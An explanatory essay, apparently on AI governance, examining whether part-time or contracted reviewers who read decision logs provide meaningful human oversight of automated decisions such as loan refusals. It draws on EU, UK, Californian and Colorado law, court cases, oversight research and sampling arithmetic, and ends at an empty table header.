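# Can Part-Time or Contracted Reviewers Provide Meaningful Human Oversight of AI Decisions by Reading Logs?

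## What reviewing AI decision logs involves

Log review means periodically reading an AI system's stored decisions after they have taken effect. Organisations use it as a form of human oversight, in which a person with some power over an automated system supervises it. They sometimes give the work to a part-time reviewer or an outside firm.

A lender, for example, might use an AI system to decide personal loan applications and email refusals within minutes. On Tuesday evenings, a contractor logs in for four hours to review the past week's refusals, which the applicants received days earlier. Each entry lists the applicant's income, debts and credit score, the system's estimate of default risk, and a short reason such as "debt-to-income ratio too high". The contractor can press "agree" or "disagree" below the entry. Pressing "agree" brings up the next one.

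The lender here is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for its decisions. Whether its contractor provides any oversight depends mostly on things her screen doesn't show, above all what happens after she presses "disagree".

### What a decision log contains and leaves out

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out what an organisation should record so that someone can review its automated decisions later. For each decision, the records should include the model's inputs and outputs, the information displayed to any human user, time stamps, the system version, unusual events, and anything people did manually. They should also cover how the organisation told the person concerned and what further process the decision set off. The records have to show what actually happened, because daily practice drifts from written procedure.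 An organisation should not keep everything, because reviewers cannot use records that contain too much to sift through.

According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), current logging focuses on technical events such as inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, and neglects who held which role and whether anyone exercised oversight. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification.

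The reasoning is often the weakest part of the record. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied, on whose authority and with what limits. He examined 25 statements of reasons from online platforms that had restricted content or accounts, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is tiny, and a language model did the coding with Brandes checking it, but the lender's queue has a similar gap. The reason "Debt-to-income ratio too high" gives neither the threshold nor the debts that the system counted.

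A log also cannot show an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that digital signatures can protect log entries against tampering but do not prove that the log is complete. To test completeness, an auditor needs a second record from a different source. Even complete records do not show what an approver understood when approving a decision, because an "agree" entry is evidence only that someone clicked "agree".

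Logs of loan refusals, however detailed, also cannot show whether the applicant would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 data on 390,644 applications to LendingClub, an American online lender. The lender issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default. It rejected the other 337,277 applications, and nobody knows how many of those applicants would have repaid. The contractor can still check whether the system applied the lender's policy to the right facts.

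### Correcting a decision and discovering a fault

Deployers want log review to correct individual decisions and to uncover faults in the system so that they can be repaired. For example, a contractor might notice that the system misread an applicant's income, and the lender would then reopen the file. A contractor might also discover that the system misreads the income of everyone whose employer pays weekly, which would require fixing the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "real-time" oversight, which stops or changes single outputs before they do harm, from "systemic" oversight, which looks for patterns across many decisions so that someone can retrain or redesign the system. The paper treats these as separate layers, often with different staff.

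To correct a decision, a reviewer needs the details of that case and a way to reopen it before the damage is permanent. Discovering a fault in the system may require thousands of cases, and data that no single case contains. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 loans from an American online platform that approves and prices loans with no human involvement. Loans to women earned a yearly return of 9.1 per cent, against 8.3 per cent for men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent. The paper attributes these differences partly to risk estimates that were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers, so that women paid more than their actual risk justified.

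Someone reading those files one at a time would have missed the pattern, which appeared only when repayments were added up by group. The law forbids the lender to collect race or gender, so the analysis relied on estimates from names and places of residence. Coots and colleagues could use repayments because they were studying the pricing of loans that the platform had granted, whereas refused applications have no repayments to compare.

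Reviewers can also correct individual cases without fixing the fault that caused them. Australia's Robodebt programme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging annual tax data, then automatically issued debt notices based on the results. Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against the averaging in individual cases, though others accepted it. The adverse rulings did not oblige the responsible department to change the method for everyone else. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts from the royal commission's report that the department neither appealed these rulings nor stopped averaging. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. That is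 about 33 decisions per person. The programme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

Reviewers can also fail in the opposite way, by examining the system without helping anyone whose case they read. In *How Much of What Quality?*, Mashaw described quality reviewers of American benefit awards who, to avoid delaying decisions, postponed their checks until it was too late to correct a wrong award. Managers could still have learned something from their findings about the quality of awards in general.

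Measuring accuracy and correcting errors can conflict when one review scheme tries to do both. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 per cent of judges' draft rulings and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. The programme was meant both to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of cases that came back on appeal. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or on cases sent back. Internal records suggested that this was because meeting the target for "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. Those attorneys worked full-time and saw rulings in draft, advantages that the lender's contractor lacks.

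### In the loop and on the loop

People who design oversight commonly distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop", but often use the terms loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define them by what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision would be made, and on the loop if the system would decide anyway but the person could prevent, change or override the result. Someone whose sign-off is compulsory is therefore in the loop, even if signing off has become routine.

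Baum and Laux then divide the on-the-loop role by timing. In synchronous oversight, the person can intervene before a decision takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, she reads logs or audits at intervals and changes what the system does next, for example by having someone adjust its settings. In anticipatory oversight, she sets limits before the system runs and revises them with experience.

The lender's contractor is an asynchronous reviewer because refusals go out before she reviews them, however short the delay. If the lender held the week's refusals until Tuesday night and then released those she had not stopped, the same four hours of review would count as synchronous oversight. If every refusal needed her approval before going out, she would be in the loop. A deployer can therefore change the kind of oversight it has without paying for more hours, provided that applicants can wait.

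On this account, asynchronous review can change the system's future behaviour but not the decision already made. Reopening a refused application is then a new decision, and the lender has to provide a way to do it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of oversight that includes reversing faulty decisions. The disagreement is largely about terminology. In practice, a late reversal helps an applicant who still wants the loan much more than one who has since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

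Baum and Laux dispute that a gate is the stronger safeguard just because no decision gets past it without a human act. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but meets none of the rest of that definition. People may be better protected by an overseer who doesn't routinely approve decisions but watches properly and can step in. Approvers are also part of the process they are supposed to watch, and may lose critical distance from it.

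This argument rests on definitions, so it establishes that compulsory approval can be empty but not how often it is. Baum and Laux also acknowledge that nobody has settled how much risk reduction counts as substantial. Their comparison covers everyone on the loop, including people who can stop a decision in time. A weekly log reader is in a weaker position, because an approver who really does read each file prevents harms that the log reader only finds out about later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for people "over the loop", its term for those who set objectives and review aggregate performance. That arrangement scales well, but the reviewers notice individual harm late.

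Rubber-stamping means routinely approving outputs without judging them oneself. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is most likely when a system usually performs well, because it is then reasonable to focus on something else. A reviewer without this bias may still rubber-stamp if she has only 40 minutes left to review 300 files.

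### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Whether a reviewer is useful depends on more than their position in the process. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that an overseer can reliably avert a risk, and so be effective, only if she meets four conditions to the degree that the setting requires: causal power (some action open to her would avert the risk), epistemic access (she knows of the risk and the action), self-control (she is able to carry the action out) and fitting intentions (she wants to). They did not write specifically about part-time or contracted reviewers, but each condition applies to them fairly plainly.

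Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards the person's input by default. The contractor's "disagree" button is a pseudo-option if it only adds a row to a spreadsheet nobody opens. As an outsider, she may not have permission to reopen a file, and her findings may pass through an account manager before they reach anyone who can change the model. Someone who works on Tuesday evenings is also absent when the lender's staff decide what to change. Causal power does not require direct control, however. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough that the overseer can disregard an output and report the problem to the system's provider.

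Short hours make it harder for a reviewer to get epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, because they leave little time for each file. A reviewer who comes in once a week may also miss the news that the lender switched to a new model on Thursday, and will then read the next batch as if it came from the old one. Her contract can limit what she sees if confidentiality terms withhold complaints, repayment data or the full lending policy. If her queue contains only refusals, she can't compare refused applicants with approved ones who have the same income and debts, which is one of the most natural checks.

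Self-control covers attention as well as freedom to act. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reading near-identical refusals for four hours after a day at another job could have the same effect. A part-time reviewer who starts fresh and reads logs for two hours may well be more alert than somebody who reads them all week. But a reviewer whose paid time ends at ten o'clock may have to abandon a suspicion she would otherwise have followed up.

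A contract most directly affects the last condition, fitting intentions. A firm that pays by the file rewards speed, and a reviewer who hopes for a renewal may guess that the lender wants few disagreements. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that people who must file a report after each override may leave bad outputs alone. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that motivating and satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely, but a few isolated hours a week offer little motivation or satisfaction. Employees also have conflicts of interest. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfair selection. An outside reviewer with no hiring or sales target would not have that conflict.

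Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. By that reasoning, a contractor who cannot get a refusal reopened, or cannot see enough to judge it, is not responsible for it, even if the log records that she agreed.

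## What laws, regulators and courts require of a reviewer

Whether log review satisfies a legal duty depends largely on the purpose of the duty. Under some laws, the rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person takes a real part in making the decision. A log reader doesn't meet that condition, because she reviews the decision after it is made. Other provisions entitle people to have a person reconsider an unfavourable decision. A log reader can do this if the deployer passes her the cases of people who ask. Deployers may also have a duty to supervise a system for as long as they use it, and reading logs is an obvious way to do so.

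### The European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A deployer may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A deployer that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

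In joint guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture" to take a decision outside Article 22. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automatically generated profiles, with no actual influence on the result, does not count as human involvement.

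The lender sends its refusals within minutes, before the contractor reads them on Tuesday, so they are solely automated decisions however carefully she reads. She could still provide the human intervention that an applicant requests afterwards. The guidelines call for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. Her screen shows only a few figures and a one-line reason, so she would also need the underlying payslips and bank statements.

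Article 22 places the duty to provide this intervention on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. A controller may hire an outside firm under a written contract, but the firm may handle the data only on the controller's documented instructions. These rules do not exclude a contracted reviewer, but the lender still answers for the review. If the lender's instructions dictated her conclusions, she would lack the authority that the guidelines require.

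The AI Act adds duties that apply even if nobody complains. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the lender's system would fall under both articles if it operated in the EU. Under the 2026 amendments, the two articles apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the lender's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

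Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context, and for most systems it does not require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Because the law requires a prior check only in that case, periodic review is probably lawful as part of the oversight of a loan system. It is unlikely to be enough by itself, because a contractor who works on Tuesday evenings cannot stop a system that starts refusing every applicant on Thursday morning. Someone else must be able to stop the system when the contractor is not working.

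Log review fits the monitoring duties in Article 26 better. Deployers must monitor the system's operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. A contractor who finds that the system misreads weekly pay could give the lender such a reason, if her report reaches someone who understands what it means.

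In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight. The Supervisor warned that adding a person to an automated process can create false reassurance when that person has no real means of intervening. The paper is not binding, but it emphasizes working conditions, which Articles 14 and 26 cover only in general terms such as "necessary support".

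### Britain and California

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new provisions, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now automate more decisions than before, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

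The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, describes a reviewer who weighs and interprets the system's recommendation, considers all available input data along with other factors, and has the authority and competence to disagree. The Commissioner also expects the review to happen before the organisation applies the result to the individual. The contractor's review could therefore count as human involvement if the lender held its refusals until Tuesday night, but she would have to weigh every refusal, including those she lets stand.

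California takes a similar position in its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which apply from 1 January 2027. They cover systems that substantially replace human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the power to decide the case or change the result based on that analysis. A business that meets all three is outside the regulations. The second requirement is the hardest to meet by reading logs, since a log entry may contain little beyond the information the system used.

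California's regulations generally require covered businesses to let people either opt out of an automated decision process or appeal the decision afterward to a human reviewer with authority to overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the regulations cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. A small lender might not be covered.

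California has gone further with SB 947, signed in September 2026, which covers the use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. As introduced, the bill barred employers from relying solely on such a system and called for a person to investigate independently and look for corroborating evidence. Reading the system's log would not be enough, because the reviewer would have to look beyond the record the system produced.

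### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's requirements for the reviewer are much more detailed. Its Senate Bill 26-189 became law in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The law applies to automated decision-making technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and insurance. People who receive an adverse outcome may request "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. Under the statutory definition, as summarised by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider primary evidence, be trained for the review, not default to the system's output, and have access to information about the system's inputs, limitations and principal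 factors.

Colorado's Department of Law proposed rules to implement the statute in August 2026 and revised them in October. The August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, requires the reviewer to be independent. Whenever feasible, this means someone who did not make the original decision and is not a subordinate of the person who did. The lender's contractor would easily meet this requirement, because a machine made the decision and she has no boss at the lender. But she may depend on the lender for her income, and the draft does not address reviewers whose firm wants to keep the deployer as a client.

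The draft also treats freedom from pressure as part of a reviewer's authority. Upper management must not steer her decision, and the deployer must protect her from potential retaliation. An employee might fear dismissal or a poor appraisal. A contractor is more likely to lose hours or not have her contract renewed, and the draft leaves open whether either would count as retaliation.

A reviewer's knowledge of the subject must match the nature of the decision and the harm it has done. Her training must cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the system considered, and the subject itself, well enough for her to recognise when further evidence would be valuable and to understand it. Someone who has learned only how to operate the review screen would not qualify, but a former loan underwriter working four hours a week might qualify.

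The draft bars any ADMT from assisting in the review, not just the system that made the decision, so the lender apparently could not give its contractor a second model that scores refusals for likely mistakes. Simpler tools are probably still allowed, since the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not count a tool as ADMT if a person uses it solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review of administrative processing.

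The evidence a reviewer has to examine depends on what may have gone wrong. If the system seems to have malfunctioned, the deployer may correct it and run the decision again. If it lacked important information or used the wrong factors, the reviewer would probably need to look at further evidence from the person affected. In one of the Colorado Department of Law's examples, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because of past violations of the rental agreement. The system had no record that investigators had cleared the tenant of some of them. Checking that the software worked would not supply that fact, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence.

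Another example requires much less of the reviewer. A shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer checks that the system worked properly and finds that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. She may confirm the refusal without examining the underlying evidence, which is close to what the lender's contractor already does. The example doesn't fit well with the draft's own definition of meaningful human review as review that could change the adverse outcome, because this check would miss an incorrect credit score.

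The deployer has 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review, and where possible it must suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. Six or seven Tuesdays fall within 45 days, so the contractor could meet the deadline if she could review all the requests in 24 to 28 hours. The draft sets no minimum time per case, but it requires deployers to keep timestamps of each review, along with the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the evidence available to her and her written justification. A regulator could use the timestamps to identify rushed reviews, such as forty refusals confirmed in twenty minutes.

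A deployer can avoid the duty by showing, with specific evidence, that review is not commercially reasonable. The factors include the deployer's size, the cost of the review, how much harm the decision did, whether it can be reversed, and whether qualified reviewers are available. A shortage of qualified reviewers can therefore count in a deployer's favour, which weakens the incentive to train them. The draft presumes that review is reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

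All of this concerns individual cases that someone has contested. A different part of the August draft deals with finding faults across many cases. It would require developers to give deployers instructions, as appropriate, on collecting and analysing aggregate data about the system. The provisions on meaningful human review do not require the reviewer to look for patterns.

### When a human decision still counts as automated

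Colorado also had to decide when a person who has seen a system's output is really making the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed presuming that an output, such as a score or recommendation, materially influences a decision if it concerns the individual, it is consistent with the outcome, and the decision-maker either reviewed it before or during the decision or saw data it had screened. A loan officer who sees a high-risk score and then refuses the loan would trigger the presumption, even if the payslips alone convinced her.

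The notice proposed two versions of the rule. Standard 1 would have covered any output with more than a trivial effect on the decision. A deployer could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the officer recorded her own judgement before seeing the score, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a consistent cut-off documented in advance. Standard 2 covers an output only if it was a substantial factor in the decision. The deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial other information, that this information supported the outcome, and that she had the authority and subject knowledge to decide based on it.

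*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) reports that the department chose Standard 2 for its October draft and kept the presumption. Standard 1 offered more reliable proof, because a judgement recorded before the score appears cannot be a reaction to it. Under Standard 2, an officer who looked at the score first and then read the file to confirm it could leave much the same record as one who made up her own mind.

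Log review cannot rebut the presumption under either standard, because the evidence has to concern the person who made the decision, and the contractor reads the file days later.

### Objections from business and from consumer groups

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, opposed much of the August draft. Writing for the Chamber in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that small firms and specialised fields may have too few qualified people for independent review. He wanted the department to remove the ban on ADMT assistance because he thought the ban could make review slow and extremely costly for deployers with thousands of adverse outcomes. He also warned that detailed records of every review would expose businesses to litigation.

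Crenshaw says the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. Holland & Knight's longer summary of the definition includes primary evidence, access to information about the system, and not defaulting to its output, so some of the detail he objects to has a basis in the statute. His objection is stronger for protection from retaliation and separation from the original decision-maker, which that summary does not mention. The securities industry association SIFMA (2026) made a narrower version of this objection, proposing competence and authority as the test instead of organisational separation.

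The August draft states that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". Crenshaw replied that this implies the opposite about a reviewer who confirms a decision, and asked the department to state that reaching the same conclusion as the system does not by itself show a lack of meaningful review. This is the Chamber's best argument, because if a system is right 98 times in 100, a perfect reviewer will confirm 98 of its decisions. In earlier comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) had proposed asking whether the reviewer has the practical ability and authority to override an output, whether or not she routinely does so.

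That test would be too easy to pass, however. A contractor with a working "disagree" button and permission to use it has the ability and authority to override, even if she presses "agree" three hundred times without reading. Her override rate doesn't show whether she reviews carefully either, because a low rate could come from a good system with a careful reviewer or a bad system with a careless one. Telling them apart requires knowing how many of the decisions she confirmed were wrong.

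AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, told the department that businesses might have two months or less to prepare once the requirements were settled, and that setting up review requires qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and a documentation system. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups repeated the request for more time at the hearing on 26 October. According to Crenshaw, the department wrote in its letter accompanying the October draft that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations come into compliance. A deployer short of time might well hire an outside firm that already employs reviewers.

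Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), EPIC, CFA and Fairplay argued that a human "rubber stamp" at the end should not exempt a decision from the law. They also criticised the statute for giving a business up to 60 days to cure a violation if the department considers a cure possible. By then, they said, someone else has probably taken the job or apartment, or bought the house the applicant wanted to finance. In October, EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm.

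The argument about cures also applies to log review. The Colorado General Assembly recognised the problem of late correction in health insurance when it set out to prohibit automated systems from making adverse coverage determinations without qualified human review. Even a qualified reviewer cannot satisfy such a rule by reading the log after the decision.

None of the main European, British, Californian or Colorado provisions sets a minimum number of hours or minutes per case. They differ more in what else they require of a reviewer.

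| Provision | Expertise | Authority | Independence | Outside reviewers | Can review after the decision satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Competence to change the decision | To change the decision | Not mentioned | No specific rule; the controller stays responsible | Only as the intervention that a person requests |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and training | Necessary authority, including means to reverse outputs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Partly, as one element of supervision |
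| British data protection law after the 2025 Act | Left to guidance | Left to guidance | Left to guidance | No specific rule | Only as the intervention that a person requests |
| California's "human involvement" | Knows how to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No, though a later human appeal can replace the opt-out |
| Meaningful human review in Colorado's August draft | Subject knowledge and training | To approve, modify or override | Separate from the decision-maker, free of steering and retaliation | Not mentioned | Yes, when a person requests it |

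A deployer keeps its duties despite the silence on outsourcing. When the Colorado Department of Law invited comments, it asked whether deployers should remain responsible for every obligation if a vendor runs the ADMT for them. An example in its August draft suggests they should. In it, an insurer hires an outside administrator whose system denies a claim, and the insurer must still provide the required disclosure. Both passages concern firms that operate the system. A firm that only reviews the system's decisions has even less basis for taking over the deployer's responsibility.

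### What courts have wanted to see

Judges have rarely examined human reviewers in detail, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud, and the drivers argued that these were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that employees on its risk team in Kraków had investigated the signals manually. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, along with Uber's explanation that two employees had to agree before it closed an account.

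The appeal court did not accept this, because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic and had not explained their qualifications or level of knowledge. The court therefore treated the closures as automated decisions and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached those decisions. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not fully complied in two drivers' cases and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

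The Kraków reviewers were Uber's own staff and, according to Uber, acted before the accounts were closed. Both points put them in a stronger position than the lender's contractor, but Uber still lost because it could not prove what they had done. A deployer that relies on an outside firm may find this harder to prove, because the firm holds the training records and knows who worked on which case. The deployer would need a contract that gives it access to that information.

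SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

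The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a bank that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A human reviewer at the bank has the same problem, because she can check that the score is below the bank's threshold, but she cannot review the most important part of the decision if she has neither the data behind the score nor the power to change it. The judgment and Colorado's presumption similarly mean that a result does not become a human decision merely because a person acted on the score.

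### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

Courts can find that a particular review was not meaningful. In 2022 the scholar Ben Green made a more general objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveyed 41 policies from various countries. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep discretion over an algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human input. All of them relied on people being able to oversee algorithms, and Green argued from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and often follow bad advice and override good advice.

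Green concluded that oversight rules not only fail to help but also do harm. They make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because having a human involved seems to address the objections. They also shift blame towards front-line staff and away from the officials and vendors who chose and built the system. Requiring "meaningful" review, by people with training and the authority to override the system, does not avoid the problem if those people still miss the errors.

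He proposed moving the work of oversight from individuals to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as intended. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and approve or reject the plan. The agency would bear the burden of proof, and a promise that somebody will check the outputs would not meet it.

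Johann Laux, who later defined asynchronous review with Baum, drew a less drastic conclusion from similar evidence in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He accepted that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by designing institutions that do not depend on trusting them, and he applied this approach to AI oversight. His principles include limited terms for overseers, collective decisions, transparency and accountability. For the lender, this might mean rotating contractors and having a second person independently read some of the same files. The lender could also use the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues to identify which part of its arrangement needs repair.

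Institutional oversight still requires someone to examine the agency's evidence, and that person may also be overworked or deferential. Green was writing about governments, which have legislatures and public consultations. A private lender has no obvious equivalent, although a financial regulator could demand the same evidence before the lender relies on human review.

Green's evidence applies less to review that a person requests. The tenant in Colorado's example tells the reviewer which violations are wrong and sends proof, so the reviewer does not have to find the error unaided. Abolishing her role would also leave the tenant with nobody to show the proof to. A log reader has to find the wrong refusals without such help, in a queue where most entries may be right, which is much closer to the task that Green believes people do badly. By his standard, the lender should first measure how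 many wrong refusals its contractor catches, but none of the provisions in Europe, Britain, California or Colorado's August draft requires this.

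## How much a limited number of reviewer hours can detect

No law described so far sets a number of minutes per case, but a deployer can work out how many logs a reviewer can read in a given number of hours. Suppose the lender makes 20,000 loan decisions a month. It doubles its contractor's time from four hours a week to eight and adds approvals to her queue, which used to hold only refusals. She needs about 10 minutes to read a log properly. Eight hours a week is about 34.7 hours a month, so she can read about 208 logs, or 1 per cent of the decisions.

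### The capacity condition

Reviewers can check every decision only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of decisions, L is the review time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available (Naito, 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*). The lender's decisions need 200,000 minutes of review a month, and the contractor has 2,080. Reading everything would take about 21 full-time reviewers. Working alone, she would have six seconds per log.

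When volume exceeds capacity, either some decisions go unread or each one gets less attention. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Naito's L also covers acting on what the reviewer finds, as well as reading. If the contractor spends an hour writing up each wrong refusal, she will read fewer than 208 logs.

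Naito argues that hiring reviewers only postpones the problem if the workload grows by a percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount. At 30 per cent annual growth, doubling capacity postpones it by 2.6 years. For the lender, a second contractor would raise coverage to 2 per cent, but growth would bring it back to 1 per cent in under three years. Naito describes the assumption about capacity as an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies the argument to fields such as patents and peer review, where anyone can submit. An organisation that controls its own caseload may be able to hire fast enough to keep up.

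### The chance of catching at least one error

Since the contractor can't read everything, the lender gives her a random sample. Let p be the error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong, and s her catch rate, the share of the wrong decisions she reads that she marks as wrong. The chance that any one log contains an error that she catches is p × s. The chance that she catches nothing in that log is 1 − ps, and the chance that she catches nothing in n logs is (1 − ps)^n. Her chance of catching at least one error is therefore:

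1 − (1 − ps)^n

Suppose 2 per cent of the decisions are wrong and she notices half of the errors she reads. Then ps is 1 per cent, and she has about an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one error in 208 logs. But 400 of the month's decisions are wrong. About four of them are in her sample, and she catches about two, leaving about 398 uncorrected.

The chance of finding an error depends on the number of logs she reads, but the share of errors she corrects depends on the fraction of all logs she reads. If the lender grew to 2 million decisions a month with the same error rate, she would still have an 88 per cent chance of finding an error in her 208 logs, but she would correct about 2 of the 40,000 wrong decisions. Reading a small sample can therefore be a sensible way to discover that a system makes mistakes, even when almost none of the people affected have their decisions corrected.

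Rarer errors are much harder to find. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, twenty people a month would get a wrong decision, and her chance of catching at least one of these errors in a month falls to about 10 per cent. Even this estimate assumes that she still notices half of the errors in the logs she reads, although people tend to miss more errors when they are rare.

The reviewer can also catch individual errors without discovering the fault that causes them. At an error rate of 2 per cent she catches about two errors a month on average, and if a bad update doubled the rate she would catch about four. But she would catch four or more in about one month in six even if the rate had not changed, and she would still catch two or fewer in about one month in five after the update. She may learn more from what the errors have in common. Two misread weekly wages in the same month would be worth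 investigating, even if the total number of errors was normal.

The formula also assumes that she is equally likely to notice every kind of error. Suppose she catches every arithmetic error but never notices a misread income, because the log doesn't include the payslip. Her average catch rate might still be 50 per cent, but spending more hours on the logs wouldn't help her find misread incomes. The formula leaves out false alarms too. If she wrongly disputed 2 per cent of the correct decisions, she would raise about four false alarms a month alongside her two real catches, and someone would have to check all six.

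Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) use the same calculation for a different kind of check in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that independent auditors question AI developers about work that AI largely did for them, to test whether anyone responsible understands it. An audit fails if nobody does. They calculate how many audits it would take to find at least one failure, assuming that auditors choose the work at random, that failures are independent of each other, and that auditors never miss a failure (a catch rate of 100 per cent). The table adds the lender's figures for comparison.

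| What the reviewer checks | Share that fails or is wrong | Catch rate | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
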